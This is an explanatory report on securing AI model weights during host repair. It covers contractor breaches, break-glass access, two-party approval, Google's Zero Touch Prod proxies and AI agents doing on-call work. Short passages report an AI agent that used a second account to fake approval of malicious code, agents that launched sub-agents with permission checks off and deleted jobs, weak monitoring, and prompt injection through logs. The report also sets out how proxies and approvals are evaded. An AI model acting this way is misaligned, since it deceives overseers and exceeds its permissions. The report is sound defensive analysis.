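A news report from that April may concern the same incident. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, and that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly found the model by combining that person's login with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had reached beyond the vendor. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it was not clear which vendor was involved.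 The month and the model match, but neither account of the Risk Report connects the two stories. If both describe the same incident, people whom no vendor had hired or vetted were using the model.

The Risk Report also disclosed a larger problem with the same kind of workforce. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. The Next Web reports that this traffic included about 133 million exchanges and involved about 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts. Anthropic staff read the 62 high-risk conversations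 that came neither from the company's own teams nor from deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The contractors apparently couldn't reach the weights, which is mildly reassuring. Anthropic could end the misuse by revoking their access, as with other API abuse.

### Laptops, bribes and late warnings

Okta did not control Sitel's laptop or its own employee's Google account, and this was a weakness in both cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies save money by letting staff use their own computers, but hackers had moved from those computers into company networks.

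Hackers also bribe employees. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for phone company employees who would transfer customers' numbers to phones it controlled. The usual bribe may be much smaller, since a researcher told the board that some shop workers had accepted $500 to $1,000. The board notes that these jobs tend to pay little and involve little vetting.

Better pay would only partly protect against bribery. One of Microsoft's digital escorts on $28 an hour would earn $1,120 in a 40-hour week, so the advertised bribe is about 18 times their weekly pay. An engineer on $300,000 a year earns less than $6,000 a week, so the same bribe would still be more than three times their weekly pay. Higher pay might keep people from taking small bribes, and it gives them more to lose, but a company still has to limit what one bribed person can do.

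Slow reporting between companies also seems to be common. The board cites a survey in which only 34% of respondents believed that a supplier would tell them about a breach, and more than half had suffered a breach through a supplier in the previous year. A contractor has reasons to keep quiet until it is sure of the facts, since it could face lawsuits and lose other clients. The client needs to know much earlier, because it may have to replace keys or shut accounts while the contractor is still investigating.

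If an AI company outsources its help desk, a worker there who can reset an on-call engineer's login may be able to do whatever that engineer can do on an inference host, so the company should count that worker among the people with access. Outsiders can also exploit the help desk. The board describes callers who had collected the answers to an employee's security questions and used them to persuade support staff to reset the employee's login. After its 2023 breach, Okta advised customers to check visually who was asking before resetting a privileged user's login.

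### Why companies still use contractors

Keeping one technician on site for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with hosts in ten buildings would need 42. The fleet of 1,000 hosts imagined earlier would have only about two hardware interruptions a day, so most of those technicians would have little to do. A contractor can share its technicians among several clients in the same building and charge each client for a fraction of their time.

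Contractors and manufacturers may also have skills that an AI company can't easily hire, and they can supply a second shift in another time zone much faster than the company can open an office there.

Sharing staff among clients makes a contractor a more attractive target, since hackers who break into it may reach many of those clients. After the Lapsus$ attacks, some companies took the work back in-house. Others kept the contractor and tried to raise its standards, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had trouble verifying the improvements and had few ways to hold the contractor to account. Most contracts did not make clear who was responsible for what.

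### What to control directly and what to put in the contract

The board recommends that a contractor's staff meet the same security standards as the client's own staff. For highly sensitive work, it suggests that they use the client's hardware and follow the client's security procedures. The table applies this advice and Okta's experience to a company that lets contractors work on inference hosts.

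| Weakness | What the client can do itself | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged laptops | Supply the laptops and refuse logins from any others | No client work on other devices |
| Tools that reach too far | Give each role a short list of tasks, and keep passwords out of shared chat | Same-day notice when someone leaves or changes jobs |
| Bribery | Require a second approval, from the client's own staff, for anything that could expose weights | Background checks to the client's standard, with a right to audit them |
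| Slow reporting | Keep its own complete logs of what contractors do | Notice of a suspected breach within hours, and access to the evidence |
| Secrets in support files | Remove or cancel them before sending | Deletion of the files after a fixed period |

The measures in the middle column are more dependable because they work even if the contractor is careless. A contract mostly gives the client a claim for damages afterward, and few contractors could pay for the loss of a leading model.

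The right to see evidence is an exception, since the client can't get that evidence any other way. Sitel's investigators finished their analysis on February 28, but Okta received nothing until March 17. Okta could have started checking its own logs in January or February if the contract had entitled it to preliminary findings. The two companies should also rehearse a breach together, so that the right people at each know whom to call.

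A large GPU manufacturer may refuse such terms because it has many customers and an AI company can't easily switch suppliers. The AI company's main protection is then to control what the manufacturer's staff receive, for instance by sending a test program instead of a memory dump.

Okta could drop Sitel within days of the screenshots because other people could answer its customers' questions. An AI company that relies on one contractor for every night shift would find that much harder. It needs enough trained employees, or a second contractor, to keep the hosts running from the day it drops that contractor.

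## How does emergency access work, and how does it fail?

A company that removes its engineers' standing access still has to let someone in when a host has a fault that an automatic restart can't fix. The usual method is *access on demand*, in which an engineer requests temporary permission and gives a reason, and the permission expires automatically after a set time. It often comes with *multi-party authorization*, a rule that a second authorized person must approve the access. *Break-glass access*, named after fire alarms behind glass, is an emergency route that overrides the normal limits. The company logs and reviews each use of it.

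### One request, from alert to review

Suppose the hang described earlier spreads, and by 3:00 a.m. it has stopped forty hosts. Restarting them no longer helps, so the on-call engineer wants to attach a debugger to one of them. The times below are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. **Alert, 3:00.** The monitoring system pages the engineer and opens a numbered incident.
2. **Request, 3:12.** The engineer asks for a shell on one named host for one hour and cites the incident.
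3. **Approval, 3:15.** The secondary engineer checks that the incident is real and involves that host, then approves.
4. **Credential, 3:15.** The access system issues a certificate that works only for this engineer, on this host, until 4:15.
5. **Session.** The engineer connects through an intermediate server, which records the commands and the output.
6. **Expiry, 4:15.** The certificate stops working.
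7. **Review, the next day.** Somebody from outside the shift compares the recording with the stated reason.

Linking emergency access to an incident makes it harder to log in without a reason, though an engineer may be able to cause a fault to get access. The approval took three minutes, which matters if the whole service is down.

With SSH, the usual program for remote shells, an expired certificate prevents new logins but doesn't normally close a session that is already open. The company has to end the session separately and look for anything the engineer left behind, such as a new account or a program that keeps running.

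### Google's version

Google (2024) describes its controls as of June that year. Programs at Google run under *production roles*, and members of a role can read, change or delete the data that the role owns. Engineers who may need this access are only *eligible* members, who can't use the role until another authorized person approves their request. Their membership then typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the engineer must also cite an ongoing emergency.

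Google used to administer its machines through SSH, and it kept shell access for years after most engineers had stopped needing it. Engineers used it for debugging and for teaching newcomers how the layers of the system fit together. They also worried that better tools might not be available in a disaster. Google first put all SSH use under central monitoring and authorization, then took shell access to production machines away from most of its staff. Those staff now send commands through a safe proxy, which checks and logs each one. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still get a shell if a second person approves.

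For its most critical services, Google has a security team check every grant of emergency access afterward. These audits help Google find both abuse and missing tools. If engineers keep needing access for the same job, Google tries to automate that job. It calls such grants "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles but gives no number. It also acknowledges that some services need longer to adopt the latest controls.

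Google waives the approval rule only during *lockouts*, when engineers can't get in by the normal route. One person may then log in alone. Google creates the SSH keys for this through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It logs a complete transcript of any session that uses them.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares two-party control to a vault that two people must open with two keys. It recommends that nobody have persistent access to the most important production systems, and argues that even small AI companies can manage this.

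By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the rule for model weights, using the security keys, written reasons and expiring permissions. The second person had to authorize each request when the employee made it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

| | Google, June 2024 | Anthropic, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Temporary membership of a production role, or an emergency shell | Access to model weights and other sensitive resources |
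| Reason | Required, and for some services it must cite a current emergency | Required |
| Time limit | Typically under a day | A limited period, plus hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts |
| Access without approval | In a lockout, with offline keys | No lockout route described |

The hourly login mainly defends against stolen credentials. An employee with a valid permission can presumably just tap the security key again. An hour is also plenty of time to copy a terabyte.

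Anyone with root access to an ordinary server can read the model weights on it. If a company applied two-party control only to the stored weight files, an operator repairing an inference host could reach the same weights without a second approval. The public descriptions don't make clear whether Anthropic treats root access to an inference host as access to weights. ai.rud.is reports that two-party approval and hourly logins were still among the ten controls Anthropic listed in August 2026. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six.

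### Who approves the cloud provider's staff?

An AI company's approval system covers its own engineers. The cloud provider's engineers work on the layer underneath, so the provider needs a system too. It can have either another of its employees or the customer approve access. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval, the customer approves it.

| | The provider's employee approves | The customer approves |
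|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the repair | Usually good | Often poor |
| Independence from the person asking | Same employer, perhaps the same team | Different employer, with the most to lose |
| Speed at night | Good if the provider has someone on duty | Depends on the customer's own rota |
| Faults that affect many customers | One approval is enough | Every customer would have to agree |

The last row describes a serious limit of customer approval. A provider can't wait for a thousand customers to answer before it repairs a network they all share, so the scheme needs an exception for large outages. The customer also sees only the requests that the provider's software sends, and has to trust the provider's claim that its staff have no other way in.

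Anthropic's 2025 standards required outside partners that run its models to have "access approval controls for model deployments". Either kind of scheme could meet that requirement. For a leading model, requiring the customer's approval seems worth the delay in ordinary repairs, since the provider can usually move the work to another host while it waits.

### Facebook locks itself out

Two large outages show why a company needs an emergency route that does not depend on its normal systems. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network connecting its data centers. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook's tool for catching mistakes in such commands let this one through because of a bug, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. A security specialist formerly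 at IBM told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for an audit tool to be a single point of failure.

Facebook's outage lasted about seven hours, partly because it disabled the access and tools engineers needed to fix it. Facebook (2021) explains that engineers could not reach the data centers in the normal way because the network was down, and that their *out-of-band* access, a separate connection meant for such occasions, was down too. Facebook had also lost DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and many of its internal tools for investigating outages depended on it.

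Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers, where its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to get into, and Facebook had designed the machines to be difficult to modify even with physical access. DatacenterDynamics adds that employees were locked out of their offices because they could not use the company's security login.

### OpenAI knows the cure but can't apply it

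On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. In each cluster, a *control plane* manages the servers, while the servers do the actual work of answering requests. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

- **2:51 p.m.** OpenAI began installing a new telemetry service on its clusters. Every server started sending expensive queries to the control plane.
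- **3:13.** Alerts went off.
- **3:16.** Engineers identified the cause, just as customers began to notice problems.
- **3:20.** The installation reached the last clusters.
- **3:40.** The effect on customers was at its worst.
- **4:36.** The first cluster recovered.
- **7:38.** All clusters had recovered.

The engineers knew within minutes that they had to remove the new service, but they could do so only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters to reduce the load, blocking network access to the administrative interface, and adding capacity to the control plane, all at the same time. Eventually they regained enough control to remove the service. The first recovery came 80 minutes after they found the cause.

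The servers could in principle have kept running without the control plane, but they relied on it to find each other through DNS. Saved addresses kept them running for up to 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the installation continued. OpenAI had tested the service on a smaller cluster and seen nothing wrong.

Kubernetes also restarts failed serving programs automatically, as on the NVIDIA cluster described earlier. A company that relies on it for nearly all its repairs can lose the automatic repairs and the engineers' tools in the same failure. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to reach an overloaded control plane, and promised to build break-glass access that would work "in any circumstances".

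### A key that works when nothing else does

OpenAI's engineers already had permission, so faster approval would not have helped. They needed a technical route that did not pass through the broken system. An emergency route should have its own network connection, its own logins and a way to find machines without DNS. Facebook's experience shows that staff also need a way to get through physical doors during an outage.

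The approval service and the central log may also be down in an emergency. A route that works in any circumstances has to work without them, which makes it attractive to a thief. Google's offline keys are a sensible compromise, because a hacker who takes over an engineer's account remotely can't use a key locked in a safe. An insider with access to the safe could still use the key. To reduce that risk, the company could require two people to open the safe, which needs no network, and replace the key after every use.

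If a company accepts approvals by phone when its approval tool is down, it needs to agree in advance on another way to confirm who is calling. Callers tricked Twitter's staff in 2020, and similar attackers could exploit phone approvals by posing as an approver.

Lockout keys probably don't need to open inference hosts. At Facebook the fault was in the network, and at OpenAI it was in the cluster's management. A company can limit the keys to network and cluster-management machines, which hold no weights. This only partly protects the weights, because somebody with full control of a Kubernetes cluster can generally start a program on any host in it, and that program may be able to read any weights on the host. The company should treat any use of a lockout key as possible access to weights until it has checked.

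A company also has to practice emergency access. A drill would show how long it takes to fetch a key, enter a building and log in without the usual tools. OpenAI's test cluster was too small to reveal its problem, so a drill on a few spare machines might also miss problems.

### Approval by habit

Approvers may stop thinking about requests that look like the last few, much as on-call engineers do with repeated alerts. Anthropic observed something similar among employees who use Claude Code, its AI programming tool. The tool usually asks users before running a command they haven't already allowed. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought people had probably stopped being careful because nearly all the commands were harmless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

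This evidence is about commands written by an AI model, which a user may see many times a day. Requests for host access should be much rarer. With twenty requests a week, as in the earlier example, and 60 engineers sharing the work, each would approve about 17 a year. That is few enough to read properly, but if a company required approval for every restart, there would soon be too many.

Companies don't seem to publish how often approvers refuse requests or how long they take to decide, but a company can measure both internally. It can also send its approvers occasional false requests, such as one citing a closed incident, and count how many they approve.

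A model could also review the access requests. Anthropic had a model check a sample of Claude Code's actions, and in an early test it caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. But in real use it flagged about 10,000 actions a week, so Anthropic had to use other models to filter and summarize them before a researcher looked at the results. A model might do better with twenty short access requests, though this test can't show that.

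### Two people, or two accounts

Two dishonest engineers can approve each other's requests. Suppose that each of the 60 engineers has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, independently of the others. By the formula used for the Twitter callers, the chance that at least one is willing is 45%. The chance that at least two are willing is much lower:

chance of at least two = 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup> − 60 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>59</sup> = 12%

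A second approver therefore makes theft much less likely in this example, but far from impossible. The 1% is an invented figure, and assuming that the two engineers decide independently probably makes the second approver look more effective than it is, since someone who wants to recruit two engineers will probably look for two who are friends.

It also matters who chooses the approver. If the requester does, they can pick an accomplice. If the access system picks at random from the nine other engineers on duty, an accomplice among them has a one-in-nine chance of being chosen. A thief can try again, but each failed attempt shows an honest colleague a strange request. The drawback of random selection is that most of the nine belong to other teams and know less about the host.

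Approval systems check accounts, so one person who controls two accounts could approve their own request. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents with internet access and their usual safeguards removed. According to ai.rud.is, one agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project. It had registered several accounts, and used a second one to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. An AI company's access system should not let strangers open accounts, as an open-source project does. But a hacker who has taken over two engineers' accounts could use the same trick, so both the requester and the approver should have to use a physical security key.

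### Approvers who can't judge the request

At 3:15 a.m., the secondary engineer can check that the incident exists, that the host is affected and that an hour is a reasonable time, but not what the requesting engineer will do once logged in. Although the request makes it look like a smaller decision, approving a shell means approving in advance every command run in the next hour.

The reason given for emergency access may also be too vague to check. "Investigate hang" would cover almost anything. If the reason is "Attach a debugger to the serving process on this host, because its call stacks stop in the same function each time", the approver can look up the call stacks, and the reviewer can compare the stated action with the recording.

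Microsoft's digital escorts had the same difficulty with individual commands. A company can reduce it by having engineers request one tool for one purpose, with a shell as the last resort. If a request could expose weights, the approver should know the serving program well enough to suggest a less intrusive way to get the evidence. If nobody with that knowledge is awake, the company can move traffic to other hosts and leave the broken one alone until morning. That would not work for a fault spreading across the fleet, as in the example, so the company also needs an expert it can wake.

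### Exceptions that become routine

Most strict systems have exceptions, often for good reasons, such as an old tool that doesn't support the new login. It is easy to forget to remove these exceptions because nothing breaks when they remain. Alzabarah's leftover permission at Twitter was one example. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, and planned to better measure whether staff closed them on time.

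Two later incidents show how much damage an old exception can do. One was the eleven-month exemption for human-feedback traffic, which also turned off its own log. In the other, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions made the agent start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the extra agents, and learned about them from the deletion.

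Neither incident involved an engineer's emergency access to a host, but a temporary permission that somebody renews every week would be just as easy to overlook. Every exception should have a named owner and an end date, and somebody other than the owner should have to renew it. Operators should also count emergency grants, because a team that uses break-glass access every week has an ordinary task for which nobody has built a tool. The setting that lifts a control should never also switch off that control's log.

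### Logs that the requester can alter

An engineer with root access to a host can usually edit the logs stored on it or stop the program that writes them, so those logs aren't independent evidence of what the engineer did. Google therefore logs SSH attempts both on the target machine and at a central proxy, where the engineer should be unable to change or stop the logging.

Even an accurate record may not be very informative. Google warns that detection based on shell commands is only reactive, and that people can evade it or disguise what they type. A session recording may show that an engineer started a script but not what the script did. The system needs to save both the commands and a copy of any script or program the engineer brings to the host.

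Monitoring can also be disabled. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that there were simple ways to turn off the monitoring of its internal AI agents. Earlier that year, a tester from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic believed the agent had meant to delete only its own, but the company had no record to confirm this.

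In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by staff or models. For host access, it also matters who runs the central log, because an on-call team that administers the log server can alter records there instead of on the host.

A company also has to decide what to do when the recorder fails. For an ordinary request, the safe choice is to refuse the login, because another host can take over the work. In a lockout, refusing could keep the whole service down, so the company can allow the login and have a second engineer sit beside the first, watch the screen and write down what happens until the recorder works again.

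## Can operators repair a host without reading what is on it?

Approvals and recordings only partly control what an operator with a shell can do. A company can instead remove the shell and let operators run only specific tasks, such as restarting a host or reading its error counts. Most routine repairs need nothing more. Unusual faults are harder to handle this way, because nobody knows in advance which command will help.

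### Zero Touch Prod

Google calls its version of this idea *Zero Touch Prod* ("prod" is short for production). Two of its engineers, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, set out the rule in a conference talk. Every change to production must take one of three routes:

- Automation makes the change, with no person involved.
- Software checks the change before it takes effect.
- Someone makes the change through audited emergency access.

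The talk is mostly about ordinary mistakes. An engineer means to stop a service in a cluster with no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and stops the service in a busy one. Another writes a quick script to reboot a few servers and delete some old data, but a wildcard in the script matches every machine. A malicious engineer, or somebody with a stolen login, could do the same damage on purpose.

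The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then about 1.4% for a team of 14 and about 75% for 1,400 engineers looking after 100 services.

Software can catch many of these mistakes. It can block commands that would stop a service that still has users or reboot a large part of the fleet at once. It can also apply changes gradually, so that a bad command affects only a few machines before someone notices.

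Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google reviewed a sample of its outage reports, judged which outages Zero Touch Prod would have helped with, and extrapolated to the rest. They give the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", so the share of all outages may be lower. The figure is a hindsight judgment by people who favored the project, and it doesn't compare outages before and after the change. It also doesn't measure protection against theft, because copying data doesn't usually cause an outage.

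### From fixed tasks to free commands

Google uses several tools to replace direct access, as part of a group of controls it calls "No Persons". The tools differ in how much they let an engineer do.

A *narrow API* is the most restrictive option. It offers a few fixed operations, such as "restart this host" or "list this host's memory errors", and returns results in a set format. Google prefers it where a team already knows which commands it needs, for instance from its written procedures. An engineer can't use it to read model weights unless somebody has built an operation that returns them.

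A *safe proxy* is an intermediary that runs commands on the engineer's behalf. It allows a longer list of commands and applies different rules to each. An engineer might be able to check how busy a machine is without asking anyone, but need a colleague's approval to delete a file.

Some teams can't predict which commands they will need. For them, Google installs a small program on each machine. The program will run any command, but only if it comes from a proxy that a security team operates. The proxy checks the command's exact wording, the reason given and how often the engineer has been making requests. If the command isn't in the team's procedures, another authorized person has to approve it. This is much slower than using a shell, but the approver can see the exact command.

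### One command through the Tool Proxy

Google's *Tool Proxy* handles the command-line programs that its engineers use for most administrative work. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, its cluster-management system:

1. **Request.** The engineer types the usual command at their own workstation, with the proxy's name and address in front.
2. **Policy check.** The proxy confirms that the engineer belongs to a group called "admin".
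3. **Approval.** Stopping a job is a sensitive action, so the proxy waits until someone in a second group, "admin-leads", agrees.
4. **Execution.** The proxy runs the command and sends the engineer the output, including any error messages.
5. **Log.** The proxy keeps a record of the request and of every check it made.

Google also set the servers to refuse administrative commands that don't come through the proxy, except in an emergency. Without that restriction, an engineer could bypass the proxy.

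The fourth step is the most important for model weights. The proxy returns whatever the command prints, so an engineer can read any file that an approved command can print, without logging in. A company could limit the output to, say, 1 MB per command, so that printing a terabyte of weights would take a million commands. But a 32-byte decryption key would fit within that limit, so the proxy should not allow any command that can print the key.

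The policy in Google's example allows any Borg command once a lead approves, and Borg can start programs as well as stop them. A company using the same policy on inference hosts would rely heavily on the approver.

### A GPU host hangs at 03:00

Suppose a company gives its on-call engineers a proxy for its inference hosts. It might divide the tasks like this:

| Action | Who can start it | Reason |
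|---|---|---|
| Read error counts and fault codes | The operator alone | They describe the hardware and contain nothing from memory |
| Drain the host | The operator alone | It only moves traffic elsewhere |
| Restart the serving program | The operator alone | The host reloads the weights by itself |
| Reimage the host (erase its disk and install a standard system) | The operator alone | The operator can't choose which system to install |
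| Capture a trace of GPU activity | The operator, with a second person's approval | It can reveal the model's architecture |
| Read the serving program's memory | Nobody | It contains the weights and users' conversations |
| Copy files from the weight store | Nobody | The repair doesn't require it |

At 03:00, one of the company's 1,000 hosts stops responding. The engineer reads the error counts, which show nothing unusual, and drains the host at 03:04. The proxy allows this because only six other hosts are out of service and the limit is twenty.

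A restart would destroy evidence, so the engineer first asks for a 30-second trace at 03:06. The secondary engineer approves it three minutes later. The trace goes to a restricted folder for the team that develops the serving program. The engineer then restarts the program, but it hangs again while loading, so they reimage the host. The host installs the standard system, proves its identity to the key service and fetches the weights. It then runs a two-hour hardware test and returns to service before 06:00.

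The engineer repaired the host without a shell and without seeing any weights. The engineer may still not know why it hung, but the developers can study the trace in the morning. If the same fault appears on other hosts and the trace doesn't explain it, the company can try to reproduce it on a test host. The company would use emergency access to read a live program's memory only if that failed.

Even actions that require no approval need careful design. If an operator could choose the disk image, they could install a system that copies the weights as soon as the host loads them. A restart command that accepts extra settings might let someone turn on full crash dumps. The safest version of each command takes only the host's name.

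### Repairs that nobody requests

In many fleets, software would handle most of this without involving staff. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for clusters with thousands of GPUs. A small program on each machine checks its health without disturbing the work in progress. If a check fails, the machine gets no new jobs, and a second program reboots it, cuts and restores its power, or passes it to the vendor. The system also tracks machines that fail the same check twice. Every repaired machine must pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to service.

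An automatic system doesn't always need to find the cause of a fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) argues that GPU time is so expensive that quickly removing a suspect machine is often better than diagnosing the fault precisely. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, ByteDance's software removes the machine immediately, without further diagnosis. If the job fails again, the software runs more thorough tests. This policy requires spare machines and is meant to save GPU time, but it also gives engineers fewer reasons to look inside a machine.

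Automation can save a lot of time. *SIGMA* reports that interruptions on its training cluster lasted 2.52 hours on average in March 2025, when staff restarted jobs by hand. By July, after the operators had introduced automatic detection and recovery based on fixed rules, the average was under ten minutes. Wen and colleagues report that automatic diagnosis at Google shortened the average hardware repair by up to 18.3%. This improvement is much smaller, probably because a technician still has to replace the part.

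The Microsoft inference service described earlier was less automated. Ranganathan and colleagues report that restarts and rerouting were only partly automatic, and that engineers still added capacity by hand. Deciding to only monitor an incident was also a manual step. In April 2025, a quarter of the serious incidents took longer than about 32 hours to resolve. In May, a quarter took longer than about 49 hours, which the researchers attribute to manual work.

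Urgent changes to code or settings took the longest, but an engineer can often make them without logging in to a host. The engineer writes the change, a colleague reviews it, and the release system installs it across the fleet. Google requires most of its production software to come from reviewed code in a trusted location.

This route has its own risk for an AI company, because the serving program has to read the weights, and anyone who gets a malicious change past the reviewer could make the program copy them too. A company that takes shells away from its operators therefore has to protect its release system as carefully as it would protect shell access.

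### How a proxy can fail

A proxy depends on people writing a great many rules correctly. Google acknowledges that the rules can contain errors, and gives its teams templates with safe defaults. Its sample policy also includes an automatic test of whether a particular command would be allowed. For protecting model weights, it would be more useful to test whether the proxy refuses the commands it should.

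The security company Doyensec tests such systems for clients. Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* lists the flaws it has found most often. Several of them would let an operator do more than the company intended:

- The proxy checks the name of a command but not the options that follow it, and some options turn a harmless program into a powerful one.
- Operators can edit the list of who belongs to each group, so they can give themselves permission.
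- A rule for one service overrides a stricter rule for the whole company.
- The proxy has one interface for requests from programs and another for typed commands, and the two apply different access rules.
- The log keeps the full output of commands, including any passwords or user data they printed.

Attackers may also deceive the proxy without breaking into it. If the proxy limits the share of the fleet that operators can reboot, an attacker can get around the limit by making dead hosts look alive. If approval requests arrive through a chat program, an attacker might forge a message to get the approver to agree to something they shouldn't.

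Doyensec also observes that operations teams usually lead these projects, so the designers tend to put keeping the service running ahead of keeping data secret. A proxy designed to prevent outages will probably restrict commands that change or delete things and allow commands that only read. That is a serious weakness for protecting weights, because someone can steal them using only read commands.

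Google runs several copies of the proxy, but a single failure could disable them all if they all depend on the same approval service or network. Czapiński and Wolafka describe fallbacks for three kinds of failure. If the approval service is down, engineers can ask to act alone, which should alert the security team. If the central log is down, the proxy's own staff can switch it to an emergency mode that stores records locally. If the whole proxy is down, engineers can ask for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access. This last fallback restores the access that the proxy was meant to replace, so an attacker might have a reason to disable the proxy.

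Somebody could also take over the proxy. Doyensec says any intruder in a company's network should look at these services first. Google argues that its proxy has little power of its own, because it passes along the engineer's identity and runs each command with that engineer's permissions. This helps if the target machine can verify the identity independently. Otherwise, whoever controls the proxy can pose as any operator on any host. The team that runs the proxy should therefore need a second person's approval to change it. At Google, that team also works through a proxy.

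### AI agents on call

Companies have begun to use AI agents for some on-call work. These agents are language models that can query monitoring systems, read logs and sometimes run commands. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 such systems, mostly from research papers. Fourteen only advised a person, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

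Commercial products now go further, although they start with limited permissions. The table includes Anthropic's in-house agent, which handles failures in the company's software build and test systems, not on inference hosts.

| Agent | Access at the start | How it makes changes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Read-only | The customer has to turn changes on, and an operator approves each one |
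| Azure SRE Agent | Read-only | The customer grants permission, then approves each change or lets the agent act alone |
| Anthropic's agent for build and test failures | Its own account, with the tools an engineer on that team needs | It usually proposes a code change, which an engineer reviews and installs |

Amazon's version resembles on-demand access, granted to a program. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* quotes Amazon's documentation, which describes the agent's permissions as a ceiling and "not a standing grant". Once an operator approves an action, the agent gets permission for that action only.

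A "read-only" label is less reassuring for an AI company than for most customers. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), since August 2026 customers have been able to give the agent any permission in Amazon's general read-only policy, along with permission to decrypt data. An agent with both might be able to read an AI company's encrypted weight files without changing anything, depending on how the company has set up its storage and keys. The agent has these permissions only if a customer deliberately adds them, and an AI company has good reason not to add them.

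According to Microsoft, the Azure agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account's permissions allow, except those that delete things or use the service that stores keys and passwords. The tool can also run a script inside a virtual machine, and Microsoft doesn't list that command among the blocked ones. A company that gave the agent broad control over a group of inference hosts might therefore be giving it something close to a shell on them.

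### How well do the agents work?

Most of the published results come from the companies that sell the agents. AWS reports that customers in its trial resolved incidents up to 75% faster, and that the agent found the right cause 94% of the time. One customer quoted by AWS put the accuracy at 84%. The 75% figure is the best case, and AWS is unlikely to quote dissatisfied customers on the product's web page.

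Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports somewhat more modest figures. Its agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it has identified the cause within four minutes. Its first diagnosis is sometimes wrong.

Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's models running, is more cautious. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said that Claude can't replace the engineers on call, though he finds it far better than people at searching logs. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a burst of server errors, and it traced them to about 200 accounts, all sending requests with exactly 22 images. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created within a short period, so the problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported the errors as a software bug.

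Claude is worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results for conversations in progress. If they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, and requests and errors rise together. Claude concluded that more users had arrived and that the company needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Claude learned to recognize this fault from written instructions, but it still mistook coincidences for causes in other incidents.

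Claude could do the New Year's Eve search using logs, request records and source code, without access to a host's memory. This is modest evidence that an agent can be useful without access to the weights. A company could test an agent before giving it more permissions. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, offer 20 tasks that require an agent to repair a real application while simulated users keep using it. The test checks that the repair was safe as well as successful. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for network repairs that automatically raises or lowers an agent's authority.

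### Fewer people, or one more account?

None of these sources reports that a company removed engineers' access after introducing an agent. If the engineers keep their permissions, the agent is one more account to protect. In the earlier example, 60 engineers with on-demand access had a combined 80 hours of access a week. An agent with standing access would add 168 hours, more than tripling the total.

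The agent's account also has unusual weaknesses. The agent reads logs and error messages, and an attacker could hide instructions in the parts written by outsiders. Forkast describes a flaw in another AI product through which a single poisoned document could give an attacker the victim's identity and cloud access. The agent's software can also have flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) records an error in the Azure agent's login checks that let outsiders obtain information. Forkast reports a second flaw in the same product, which could have given an attacker extra permissions. Microsoft has fixed it, and nobody had published a working attack.

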